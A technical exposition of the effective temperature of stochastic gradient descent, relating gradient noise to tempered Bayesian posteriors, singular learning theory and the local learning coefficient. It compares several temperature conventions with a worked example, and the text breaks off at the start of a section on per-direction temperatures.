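# The effective temperature of stochastic gradient descent, and where it fails because the gradient noise vanishes

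## SGD, gradient noise and Bayesian posteriors: the background

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic algorithm for training neural networks, and almost all modern optimizers are variants of it, as Lavie, Levi and Kahn note in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026). It lowers a loss function in many small steps, each computed from a small random sample of the training data, so the path of the parameters is partly random. A particle in a warm fluid moves in a similar way. A force pulls it downhill while collisions push it in random directions, and eventually the chance of finding it at a given height depends only on that height and the temperature.

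Bayesian posteriors can be written in the same mathematical form as the Boltzmann distribution. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) used this resemblance in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. Their method runs SGD at a constant learning rate and treats the parameter settings it visits as approximate samples from a Bayesian posterior. More recently, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes SGD as formally a sampler with a temperature that rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. This description assumes that the statistics of the gradient noise vary slowly across parameter space. Whether a particular training run has such a temperature depends on that noise.

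### The update and its noise

Let $\theta$ be the vector of all parameters and $\ell_i(\theta)$ the loss on training example $i$. The mean loss over the $n$ training examples is $L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)$. Computing its gradient takes a pass over the whole training set. SGD instead picks a minibatch of $B$ examples at random, averages their gradients into $\hat g$, and takes the step

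$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, \hat g(\theta_k),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. On average over the choice of minibatch, $\hat g$ equals the full gradient, so it splits into two parts:

$$\hat g(\theta) = \nabla L(\theta) + \xi .$$

The difference $\xi$ is the gradient noise. It has mean zero and covariance $C(\theta)/B$, where

$$C(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\nabla \ell_i - \nabla L\big)\big(\nabla \ell_i - \nabla L\big)^{\top}$$

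is the covariance of single-example gradients. Its diagonal entries measure how much the gradient for each parameter varies from one example to the next, and nothing in the definition keeps them the same from one $\theta$ to another.

A typical image classifier might be trained on 50,000 examples with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1. One epoch, or pass through the data, then takes 391 steps. The noise in each minibatch gradient has a standard deviation about 11 times smaller ($\sqrt{128}$) than that of single-example gradients. Drawing the minibatch without replacement reduces the noise covariance by a further quarter of a percent, which is negligible.

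Because $\xi$ averages over many independently chosen examples, Mandt and colleagues use the central limit theorem to treat it as Gaussian. To check how much this assumption matters, Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset with SGD and then with full gradients plus Gaussian noise of matching covariance. Both reached a test accuracy of about 89%. This suggests that the assumption matters little for generalization, but two algorithms can have the same test accuracy and still distribute their parameters differently.

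Notation used throughout:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\eta$ | learning rate |
| $B$ | batch size |
| $n$ | number of training examples |
| $\mu$ | momentum: the fraction of the previous step that the optimizer adds to the current one |
| $L$ | mean loss per training example |
| $H$ | Hessian: the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ |
| $F$ | Fisher matrix: the mean outer product of single-example score vectors |
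| $C(\theta)$ | gradient covariance: the covariance of single-example gradients at $\theta$ |

### From steps to a differential equation

Most arguments about the temperature of SGD replace the discrete steps with a stochastic differential equation, an equation for continuous motion under a force and random kicks:

$$d\theta = -\nabla L(\theta)\, dt + \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{B}}\; C(\theta)^{1/2}\, dW .$$

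Here $W$ is a Wiener process, the mathematical model of Brownian motion, whose increments over a time $\Delta t$ are independent Gaussians of variance $\Delta t$. One SGD step corresponds to a time $\Delta t = \eta$. Over that time the first term moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L$, and the second adds noise with covariance $\frac{\eta}{B}\,C \cdot \eta = \eta^2 C/B$, which exactly match the mean and covariance of a real step. One unit of time is $1/\eta$ steps, so in the running example it is 10 steps, and an epoch lasts about 39 units. If the learning rate changes during training, the elapsed time is the sum of the learning rates so far, a convention that *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) states explicitly.

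The equation only approximates SGD. Li, Tai and E show in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) that for small $\eta$, the distribution of the parameters stays close to that of SGD over a fixed stretch of time, though individual paths may not. At realistic learning rates, the equation can miss whole phenomena. For example, it has no counterpart to the instability at curvature $2/\eta$ (20 in the running example) that Schmid and Murray derive from the discrete update in *Stochastic learning flow* (2026).

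### Stationary distributions and the Gibbs form

If one trains the same network from many random seeds at a constant learning rate, the distribution of parameters across runs may stop changing after the initial descent, even though the parameters in each run keep moving. This unchanging distribution is called a stationary distribution. Claims about the temperature of SGD apply to this last phase of training. Mandt and colleagues distinguish it from an early search phase, about which they find little to say in general, and from a fairly direct approach to the minimum, during which the average gradient still outweighs the noise.

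In one special case the stationary distribution has a simple formula. Let the noise have the same strength in every direction and at every point, and write that strength as $2T$:

$$d\theta = -\nabla L(\theta)\, dt + \sqrt{2T}\, dW .$$

This is Langevin dynamics. Think of the probability density $p(\theta)$ as a fluid. The force carries it downhill, which gives a flow of $-p\nabla L$. The random kicks spread it from crowded regions to empty ones, which gives a flow of $-T\nabla p$. Now try

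$$p(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{-L(\theta)/T},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Its gradient is $\nabla p = -\frac{1}{T}\,p\,\nabla L$, so the spreading flow is $+p\nabla L$ and cancels the downhill flow at every point. Nothing moves on balance, and the distribution is stationary. Physicists call it the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution. $T$ is its temperature, or more exactly its loss temperature, because it has the units of the mean loss $L$. A low $T$ keeps the parameters close to the minima, and a high $T$ lets them wander to higher losses.

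The cancellation depends on $T$ being a single number. If the noise strength varies with position, the spreading flow becomes $-\nabla(Tp)$, which has an extra term, $-p\nabla T$, that carries probability toward places where the noise is weaker. If the strength differs between directions, the two flows generally cannot cancel. The density may then stop changing while probability keeps circulating. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, regard this state as the usual one for SGD. They still write the temperature of SGD as proportional to $\eta/B$, the nominal temperature, but as a scaling rule, and they use the Gibbs formula only for noise that is isotropic and independent of position.

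A less obvious gap is that the differential equation is guaranteed to approximate SGD only over a fixed time, whereas a stationary distribution describes arbitrarily long runs. *A Rate Transfer Method* (2026) shows that approximation errors accumulate as the time horizon grows, and that extending an estimate to long times takes a separate argument. So even with ideal noise, the step from SGD to a Gibbs distribution needs some support from experiment.

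### Posteriors and tempered posteriors

Bayesian inference begins with a prior $\varphi(\theta)$, a distribution over parameters that expresses which settings are plausible before any data come in. The model assigns a probability $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ to each label $y$ given an input $x$. If the loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability of its label, which is true of cross-entropy and, up to constants, of squared error, then the probability of all the training labels together is $e^{-nL(\theta)}$. Multiplying by the prior gives the posterior, the distribution over parameters once the data are in:

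$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto \varphi(\theta)\, e^{-nL(\theta)} .$$

A tempered posterior has one more number in the exponent, the inverse temperature $\beta$:

$$p_\beta(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto \varphi(\theta)\, e^{-n\beta L(\theta)} .$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior. As $\beta \to 0$, it approaches the prior and the data have no influence (*Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, 2026). Large $\beta$ concentrates the distribution on the parameters that fit the training set best.

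Apart from the prior, this is the Gibbs distribution with $1/T = n\beta$. The factor $n$ is easy to overlook, but it has a large effect. For 50,000 examples, the ordinary posterior has a loss temperature of $1/50{,}000 = 2 \times 10^{-5}$, so a rise of 0.001 in the mean loss cuts the density by a factor of $e^{50}$. A second scale, the posterior temperature $nT = 1/\beta$, is convenient because it equals 1 for the ordinary posterior.

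The correspondence is partly a matter of convention. In *Learning Capacity*, Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023) treat the number of samples as the inverse temperature, but they warn that this identification is pattern matching between two old subjects and that the factor $n$ comes from writing the loss as an average. The prior, however, can determine whether the distribution can be normalized. If the loss is flat along a direction that extends to infinity, $e^{-L/T}$ has infinite total mass and no constant $Z$ can normalize it. A prior that falls off at large parameter values fixes this, as can a weight-decay term in the loss.

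### The Fisher matrix and singular points

The shape of the posterior near a minimum depends on how strongly the model's predictions respond to its parameters. The score vector of an example is the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$ with respect to $\theta$. The Fisher matrix $F(\theta)$ is the average of the score vector's outer product with itself, over inputs from the data and labels sampled from the model's predicted distribution. A vector $v$ is a null direction if $v^{\top} F v = 0$, and a small move along it leaves every predicted probability unchanged to first order.

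For a correct model at its optimum, $F$, $H$ and $C$ are equal when averaged over the true data distribution. Much of the hope of interpreting SGD as Bayesian sampling depends on this equality, because it relates the noise to the curvature. The equality is less reliable for trained networks, because the matrix that affects SGD is computed from the actual labels. Huang and Deng caution that this empirical matrix is a poor approximation to the true Fisher matrix in many realistic settings.

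Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models. In the definition that Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, take from the statistician Sumio Watanabe, a model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix is positive definite everywhere. All other models are singular. Neural networks are singular, and a network with two weights is enough to see why:

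$$f(x) = abx .$$

Here $b$ is the weight into a single hidden unit and $a$ the weight out of it. Every point with $a = 0$ or $b = 0$ gives the same function, $f = 0$. For a regression with unit Gaussian noise and inputs of mean square 1, the Fisher matrix is

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix's determinant is zero everywhere, because scaling $a$ up and $b$ down by the same factor leaves their product unchanged. At the origin, every entry of the matrix is zero.

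Suppose also that the true function is $f = 0$. Up to a constant, the expected loss is $\frac{1}{2}a^2b^2$, and its minima form a cross made of the two axes. Near the point $a = 0$, $b = 1$, the loss is about $\frac{1}{2}a^2$, so it rises quadratically as $a$ moves away from zero and is flat along the $b$-axis. At the origin all second derivatives vanish, yet the loss still rises along the diagonal $a = b$, as $\frac{1}{2}a^4$. A singular point is a parameter setting at which the Fisher matrix is degenerate. The origin is an especially bad case because the quadratic approximation there is constant and captures none of the loss's variation.

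Large networks contain many instances of this structure. If the outgoing weights of a hidden unit are zero, its incoming weights have no effect. If two hidden units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Huang and Deng attribute the connected valleys of network losses, and the dense cluster of Hessian eigenvalues at zero, to symmetries among hidden units. The derivation by Mandt and colleagues assumes a positive definite Hessian at the minimum, so it does not cover such points.

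### The local learning coefficient

The usual measure of how degenerate a minimum is counts the nearby parameters that are almost as good. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of parameters near the minimum whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum loss. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this volume shrinks like a power,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. (In some cases a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ multiplies the right-hand side.)

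With a single parameter and the loss $w^2$, the condition $w^2 < \varepsilon$ holds on an interval of length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With the loss $w^4$, the interval has length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. The second interval is ten times as long as the first at $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ and a hundred times as long at $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$. A lower $\lambda$ means a more degenerate minimum, with a larger volume of parameters close to the minimum loss. A regular model with $d$ parameters has $\lambda = d/2$. The model $abx$ has two parameters and would have $\lambda = 1$ if it were regular, but at the origin the volume scales as $\varepsilon^{1/2}\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so $\lambda = 1/2$.

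Under a Gibbs distribution at low temperature, the average loss exceeds the minimum by $\lambda T$, where $\lambda$ is the exponent, so the excess is $T/2$ for the parabola and $T/4$ for the quartic. Lau and colleagues use this relation to estimate $\lambda$. They sample around the trained parameters from a tempered posterior with $\beta = 1/\log n$ (about 0.09 for 50,000 examples) and multiply the average rise in loss by $n\beta$. When they trained a ResNet18 image classifier on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with lower estimates. Raising a real temperature would also tend to lower the estimates, since it favours minima with more low-loss volume around them, but other effects of a large step could too.

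Because $\lambda$ describes the limit of vanishing $\varepsilon$, it may not describe the loss at the distances reached with a given amount of noise. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) compared sampled estimates with quadratic, Fisher-based ones at six checkpoints. At the smallest sampling radius, the two agreed to within 1.2% at every temperature, so the loss of a theoretically singular network can be nearly quadratic at short distances.

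*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) lists a non-degenerate loss among the conditions for SGD to reach a Boltzmann distribution. Langevin dynamics does not need this condition, because the two flows cancel whatever the shape of $L$, even at a singular point, provided that $Z$ is finite. The problem for SGD is its noise, since a temperature requires noise of known, constant strength. In the model $abx$, the gradient on a single example is proportional to $(b, a)$, so the noise depends on position near the singular point and vanishes at the origin. In an actual run, one number $T$ can describe where the parameters end up only if the noise stays steady enough over the region in which they move.

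## Computing the temperature and matching it to a tempered posterior

The temperature is simple to compute when the gradient noise has constant strength, the same variance for every parameter, and no correlations between parameters. The gradient covariance is then $C = \sigma^2 I$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one component of a single-example gradient and $I$ is the identity matrix.

### The isotropic case

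With $C = \sigma^2 I$ at every point, the differential equation for SGD becomes

$$d\theta = -\nabla L\, dt + \sqrt{\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}}\; dW .$$

This is Langevin dynamics with $2T = \eta\sigma^2/B$. The loss temperature, the posterior temperature and the inverse temperature are therefore

$$T = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2B}, \qquad nT = \frac{n\eta\sigma^2}{2B}, \qquad \beta = \frac{2B}{n\eta\sigma^2}.$$

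A calculation with discrete steps gives nearly the same answer. Take a single parameter with loss $\frac{1}{2}h\theta^2$. One step of SGD turns $\theta$ into $(1-\eta h)\theta - \eta\xi$, so a stationary variance $v$ must satisfy $v = (1-\eta h)^2 v + \eta^2\sigma^2/B$, which gives

$$v = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2Bh}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\eta h/2}.$$

The first factor is $T/h$, the variance of a Gibbs distribution at loss temperature $T$. The second comes from the finite learning rate. At $\eta = 0.1$, it adds 5% to the variance where the curvature $h$ is 1, doubles it where $h$ is 10, and diverges at $h = 20$, where the steps become unstable. So even with isotropic noise, the effective temperature in the sharpest directions is higher than the formula predicts.

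Momentum raises the temperature further. Each gradient moves the parameters by $\eta$ times its value on the current step, $\mu\eta$ times on the next, $\mu^2\eta$ times on the one after, and so on, for a total of $\eta/(1-\mu)$ times its value. Using this effective learning rate in the formulas multiplies the temperature by $1/(1-\mu)$, which is 10 at the common setting $\mu = 0.9$. Mandt and colleagues derive the same factor for a quadratic loss and find that momentum changes only the scale of the stationary distribution. They use $\mu$ for the damping, which is one minus the momentum, so entering 0.9 into their formula gives a factor of 1.1 instead of 10.

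The substitution works only while the effective learning rate stays well below the stability limit. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with and without momentum, tuning the learning rate at each batch size. The two optimizers reached the same test accuracy up to a batch size of about 512, and momentum did better with larger batches.

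The temperature must include $\sigma^2$ because $\eta/B$ alone depends on the units of the weights. If the units change so that every weight is ten times larger, every gradient is a tenth as large, and SGD needs a learning rate 100 times higher to follow the same path. This raises $\eta/B$ a hundredfold although the network behaves exactly as before, while the product $\eta\sigma^2$ stays the same.

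The size of $\sigma^2$ determines whether the run is hotter or colder than the Bayesian posterior. In the running example, $n\eta/(2B)$ is 19.5, so the posterior temperature is $19.5\,\sigma^2$. Suppose the network has a million parameters and its single-example gradients typically lie a distance of 10 from their mean. Then $\sigma^2$ averages $100/10^6 = 10^{-4}$, and the posterior temperature is about 0.002. That is about five hundred times colder than the Bayesian posterior, whereas $\sigma^2 = 1$ would make the run about twenty times hotter.

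The temperature also affects the prior. If weight decay adds $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, the Gibbs distribution contains the factor $e^{-\gamma\|\theta\|^2/(2T)}$, which is a Gaussian prior with variance $T/\gamma$ for each parameter. With $\gamma = 5\times10^{-4}$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, that variance is 0.78 in the running example. Raising the batch size to 2,500 lowers it to 0.04. Changing the batch size therefore changes the prior as well as $\beta$. Scaling the weight decay in proportion to $T$ keeps the prior fixed.

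### Translating between conventions

Published formulas for the temperature differ by factors of $n$, 2 and $\sigma^2$. Smith, Elsen and De define it as $\eta/B$, the nominal temperature. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) uses a "noise scale" of $\eta(n/B - 1)$, or about $\eta n/B$. The factor $n$ appears because Smith and Le work with the summed loss $nL$. The factor of 2 is missing because they write the noise strength as the noise scale times $C$, whereas in Langevin dynamics it is $2T$ times the identity.

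Smith, Duckworth and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic natural gradient descent draws posterior samples in function space*, give $\frac{\eta n}{2B}(1 - \frac{B}{n})$, which is a posterior temperature for an optimizer that divides out the size of the noise. The bracket accounts for drawing the minibatch without replacement. Entering $\eta = 0.1$, $B = 128$ and $n = 50{,}000$ gives a different "temperature" in each convention:

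| Source | Formula | Running example | Factor that gives the posterior temperature of plain SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, Elsen and De | $\eta/B$ | 0.00078 | $n\sigma^2/2$ |
| *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* | $\eta(n-B)/(2nB)$ | 0.00039 | $n\sigma^2$ |
| Smith and Le | $\eta(n/B - 1)$ | 39.0 | $\sigma^2/2$ |
| Smith and colleagues (2018) | $\frac{\eta n}{2B}(1 - \frac{B}{n})$ | 19.5 | $\sigma^2$ |

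The quickest way to identify an unfamiliar convention is to look at the exponent of the stationary distribution. If the exponent is $-L/T$, where $L$ is the mean loss over examples, $T$ is a loss temperature. If it is $-nL/T$, or the negative summed loss divided by $T$, then $T$ is a posterior temperature.

### The learning rate closest to the posterior

Mandt and colleagues approach the problem from the other end and look for the learning rate at which SGD comes closest to the ordinary posterior. Besides Gaussian noise and a positive definite Hessian, they assume that $C$ has full rank and is constant over the region the parameters visit, that the loss there is quadratic, and that the steps are small enough for a differential equation. Under these assumptions the stationary distribution is a Gaussian centred on the minimum, and its covariance $\Sigma$ solves

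$$\Sigma H + H\Sigma = \frac{\eta}{B}\,C .$$

The posterior near the same minimum is also Gaussian, with covariance $H^{-1}/n$. This comparison covers only the region around that minimum. SGD appears stationary there only because noise takes a very long time to carry the parameters out of a deep minimum, so a good match gives no information about how often runs end in another minimum.

To measure the mismatch, Mandt and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two densities, which is zero only when the densities agree. For two Gaussians with the same centre and $d$ parameters, it is

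$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(n\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma) - \log|nH| - \log|\Sigma| - d\big).$$

Taking the trace of the equation for $\Sigma$ gives $\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma) = \frac{\eta}{2B}\mathrm{tr}(C)$. The equation also shows that $\Sigma$ is proportional to $\eta/B$, so $\log|\Sigma|$ equals $d\log(\eta/B)$ plus a constant. What remains is a function of $\eta/B$ alone:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{n}{4}\,\frac{\eta}{B}\,\mathrm{tr}(C) - \frac{d}{2}\log\frac{\eta}{B} + \text{const}.$$

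Its minimum lies at

$$\eta^{*} = \frac{2B}{n}\cdot\frac{d}{\mathrm{tr}(C)} .$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}(C)/d$ is the noise variance averaged over the parameters. Substituting it for $\sigma^2$ in the isotropic formula gives a posterior temperature of exactly 1 at $\eta^{*}$. With an average variance of 1, $\eta^{*}$ in the running example is 0.00512, about a twentieth of the actual learning rate. At $\eta^{*}$ the mean training loss also exceeds its minimum by $d/(2n)$, as it does under the posterior. The spread in individual directions can still differ from the posterior's, because the noise usually varies between directions.

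A matrix of learning rates, called a preconditioner, can correct the shape. It multiplies each gradient, rescaling and mixing its components. Mandt and colleagues show that the best choice is $\frac{2B}{n}C^{-1}$. Under their assumptions the stationary covariance is then exactly $H^{-1}/n$, so SGD draws samples from the posterior. The best diagonal preconditioner uses only the variances in $C$ and takes much less memory and computation, because the size of a full matrix grows with the square of the number of parameters.

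They tested these choices on three small regression problems: wine ratings (4,898 examples, 11 features), protein structure (45,730 examples, 8 features) and the segmentation of skin in images (245,057 examples, 3 features). The first two used linear regression and the third logistic regression. They compared the results with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds artificial Gaussian noise to each step. The KL divergences from the posterior were:

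| Method | Wine | Protein | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, best single learning rate | 18.7 | 1000.9 | 0.471 |
| SGD, diagonal preconditioner | 14.0 | 678.4 | 0.921 |
| SGD, full preconditioner | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.005 |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.905 |

The theory predicted the covariance of SGD's parameters well, with close agreement between the measured covariance and the solution of the equation for $\Sigma$. But on the protein data, plain SGD was far from the posterior even at its best learning rate, so setting the average temperature to 1 does not guarantee a posterior sample, even in a convex problem with eight features. The success of the full preconditioner is encouraging, but the three problems, unlike a neural network, meet the quadratic assumption almost by construction.

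For a correct model, where $C = H$, the equation for $\Sigma$ has the solution $\Sigma = \frac{\eta}{2B}I$. Plain SGD then has the same variance in every direction, while the posterior is narrower in directions where the loss is steeper. Averaging the parameters over one epoch largely corrects this. Mandt and colleagues show that such averages have close to the posterior covariance in sufficiently steep directions. In the running example, one epoch is long enough for a direction of curvature 1, where the variance of the average is 97% of the posterior variance, but not for one of curvature 0.01, where it is only 17%.

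### Evidence from the best batch size

For neural networks, where the posterior is intractable, Smith and Le measured test accuracy instead. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 800 units on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with momentum 0.9 and a constant learning rate. Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. This best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude and, when they varied the momentum $\mu$, in proportion to $1/(1-\mu)$, as predicted. It also grew in proportion to the training set size $n$ above about 20,000 examples.

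We would expect all three results if test accuracy depended on the posterior temperature. The dependence on $n$ is perhaps the most informative, because the loss temperature does not contain $n$ and so gives no obvious reason for larger training sets to need larger batches.

However, these experiments test only proportionality, so they would have come out the same if the real temperature were a hundred times higher than the formula's. Smith and Le state in an appendix that their noise scale is proportional to a temperature only when the gradient covariance is constant and isotropic. Their Bayesian explanation of the peak concerns the choice between minima. Langevin dynamics visits each minimum in proportion to the posterior mass around it, which favours broad minima, and they propose that minibatch noise has a similar effect. They cite earlier observations that small batches avoid sharp minima.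 Regularization considerably shrank the accuracy gap between small and full batches, so the benefit of noise depended on the rest of the training setup.

### Natural gradient descent

The 2018 paper by Smith and colleagues makes a stronger claim, with an absolute temperature. It replaces SGD with natural gradient descent, which multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,F^{-1}\hat g(\theta_k).$$

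Near a minimum, where $F$ is nearly constant, one can change coordinates to $\phi = F^{1/2}\theta$. In these coordinates the update is ordinary SGD, and its noise has covariance $F^{-1/2}CF^{-1/2}/B$. If $C = F$, this is simply $I/B$, which is isotropic noise with $\sigma^2 = 1$. The posterior temperature is then

$$nT = \frac{\eta n}{2B},$$

apart from the small correction for sampling without replacement. The unknown size of the noise has dropped out, so the temperature depends only on settings that the user chooses. At a posterior temperature of 1 the update is also the same as Mandt and colleagues' best preconditioner, since $\eta F^{-1} = \frac{2B}{n}C^{-1}$ when $C = F$ and $\eta = 2B/n$.

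The proof needs $F$ to be positive definite and the learning rate to approach zero. To get $C = F$, it also needs the model's predictions on the training inputs to approach the true distribution of labels. If an image has a 70% chance of the label "cat", the model must predict 70%, even though the training set contains just one label for that image.

Smith and colleagues tested the formula by setting $B = \eta n/2$, where it predicts a posterior temperature of 1. Their most direct test used logistic regression with two parameters, 1,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.1, which gives a batch size of 50. After 5,000 steps of burn-in, the next 5,000 parameter settings had nearly the same spread as a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. Langevin dynamics with full gradients and added noise gave much the same result.

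For neural networks, they again relied on test performance. They trained a network with 40 hidden units on 1,024 digit images, each reduced to 10 random features, and averaged the predictions of 500 successive parameter settings. At a learning rate of 1/8, the test loss of this ensemble was lowest at a batch size of 64, the predicted value of $\eta n/2$. With 4,096 images, the best batch size was 256, which also matched the prediction. With 16,384 images, the minimum was too flat to test the prediction precisely. In a convolutional network with 3,490 parameters, the test loss rose quickly once the predicted temperature exceeded 1.

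The agreement is impressive, since nobody fitted a constant to obtain it. It is still indirect evidence for the networks, because a Bayesian ensemble should predict best at temperature 1 only if the prior and the model are reasonable. The small network also needed extra regularization to reach a stationary distribution. Both networks needed a constant of 0.1 added to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, and this addition lowers the temperature in directions where $F$ is small. Compressing the images to 10 features made the task much harder and probably helped keep the gradients noisy.

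### The running example and Watanabe's temperature

Under the 2018 formula, the running example has a posterior temperature of 19.5, or $\beta \approx 0.051$. At the same learning rate, SGD would need a batch size of 2,500 to reach the ordinary posterior (2,381 with the correction for sampling without replacement). These values hold for natural gradient descent, or for plain SGD with isotropic noise and $\sigma^2 = 1$.

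| Batch size | Posterior temperature | $\beta$ | Corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 19.5 | 0.051 | the running example |
| 231 | 10.8 | 0.092 | $\beta = 1/\log n$ |
| 2,500 | 1 | 1 | the ordinary posterior |

The middle row is the temperature at which Lau and colleagues estimate the local learning coefficient. It comes from Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, whose aim was to compute the Bayes free energy,

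$$\mathcal{F} = -\log\int \varphi(\theta)\,e^{-nL(\theta)}\,d\theta .$$

This is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model and its prior together assign to the training labels. Statisticians use it to compare models, but the integral is hard to compute directly. One way around this is to put $\beta$ in the exponent and differentiate. The derivative of $-\log\int\varphi\,e^{-n\beta L}d\theta$ with respect to $\beta$ is the average of $nL$ under the tempered posterior, written $\mathbb{E}_\beta[nL]$. At $\beta = 0$ the integral is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so

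$$\mathcal{F} = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_\beta[nL]\,d\beta .$$

The free energy is therefore the mean of $\mathbb{E}_\beta[nL]$ over all inverse temperatures between 0 and 1. By the mean value theorem, as *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) explains, $\mathbb{E}_\beta[nL]$ equals the free energy at some $\beta^{*}$ in that range. This $\beta^{*}$ is unique because $\mathbb{E}_\beta[nL]$ strictly decreases as $\beta$ rises, at a rate equal to the variance of $nL$ under the tempered posterior. This variance is the counterpart of the energy variance in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025).

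The value of $\beta^{*}$ follows from two approximations for large $n$, where $L_0$ is the loss at the best parameters and $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient:

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[nL] \approx nL_0 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}, \qquad \mathcal{F} \approx nL_0 + \lambda\log n .$$

The two are equal when $\beta = 1/\log n$. Because $\lambda$ cancels, one can choose the temperature without knowing how degenerate the model is. Watanabe proves that $\beta^{*}\log n$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows, including for singular models, so a single simulation at $\beta = 1/\log n$ can replace a series at different temperatures. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) shows that the free energy of a singular model can contain a further term in $\log\log n$, so the agreement holds only to leading order.

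This argument does not involve SGD. If $\sigma^2 = 1$, the running example is within a factor of two of Watanabe's temperature, but this is a coincidence of the chosen batch size and learning rate. Someone who estimates a learning coefficient at $1/\log n$ has chosen a convenient temperature for the sampler, and the estimate is not evidence that training took place at that temperature.

### The mapping in a 2026 study of grokking

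*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* is a current example of work that uses this mapping. Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. The paper explains it as a move from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one with a lower local learning coefficient. Bayesian theory favours the generalizing solution because more posterior mass lies around it. Applying this preference to training requires some link between SGD and the posterior.

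An appendix makes the link by treating SGD as a sampler at temperature $\eta(n-B)/(2nB)$. It sets the gradient covariance to the identity (isotropic noise with $\sigma^2 = 1$) to get the Gibbs form, and it also assumes that the noise is non-degenerate to get convergence. The appendix also allows the covariance to take its equilibrium value instead, but in general a constant covariance matrix gives the Gibbs form only if it is a multiple of the identity.

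The appendix also misplaces a factor of $n$. The loss in the differential equation is a mean over examples, so the stationary density is $e^{-L/T}$, but the appendix writes $e^{-nL/T}$. With the settings of the running example, $e^{-L/T}$ gives $\beta \approx 0.051$, a distribution much more diffuse than the posterior, while $e^{-nL/T}$ gives $\beta \approx 2{,}570$, a much more concentrated one. The error does not affect the paper's formulas for the learning coefficient, which do not use this temperature. The paper's discussion of limitations lists a complete theoretical connection between posterior concentration and SGD as an open problem.

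### Assumptions behind the number

The formula $n\eta\sigma^2/(2B)$ returns a value for any run whose gradient variance one can estimate. For that value to be the inverse temperature's reciprocal in an actual tempered posterior, several conditions have to hold:

- **Shape.** The noise has the same variance in every direction, or a preconditioner makes it so.
- **Remaining noise.** Single-example gradients still differ from one another at the end of training, so $\sigma^2$ has not fallen to nearly zero.
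- **Full rank.** The noise acts in every direction in which the posterior has any width.
- **Constancy.** The noise keeps the same strength across the region that the parameters visit, including near singular points.
- **Optimizer.** Each update is a fixed learning rate times the gradient, possibly with momentum. An optimizer that rescales gradients by their recent size changes both the noise and the force.
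- **Weight scale.** The loss and the weight decay together define a stationary distribution over the weights. In a normalized network, the length of a weight vector may affect the step size without affecting the predictions.
- **Stationarity.** The learning rate is constant and small compared with $2/h$ in the sharpest direction, and the run is long enough for the distribution to settle.
- **Agreement with the posterior.** The parameters, or at least the predictions, of independent runs have the distribution that the tempered posterior assigns to them, including the balance between different minima.

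## Checking the shape of the noise: one temperature or one per direction

The isotropic formula assumes that single-example gradients vary by the same amount in every direction. In a trained network they vary far more in steep directions than in flat ones, so each direction has its own temperature.

### A temperature for each direction

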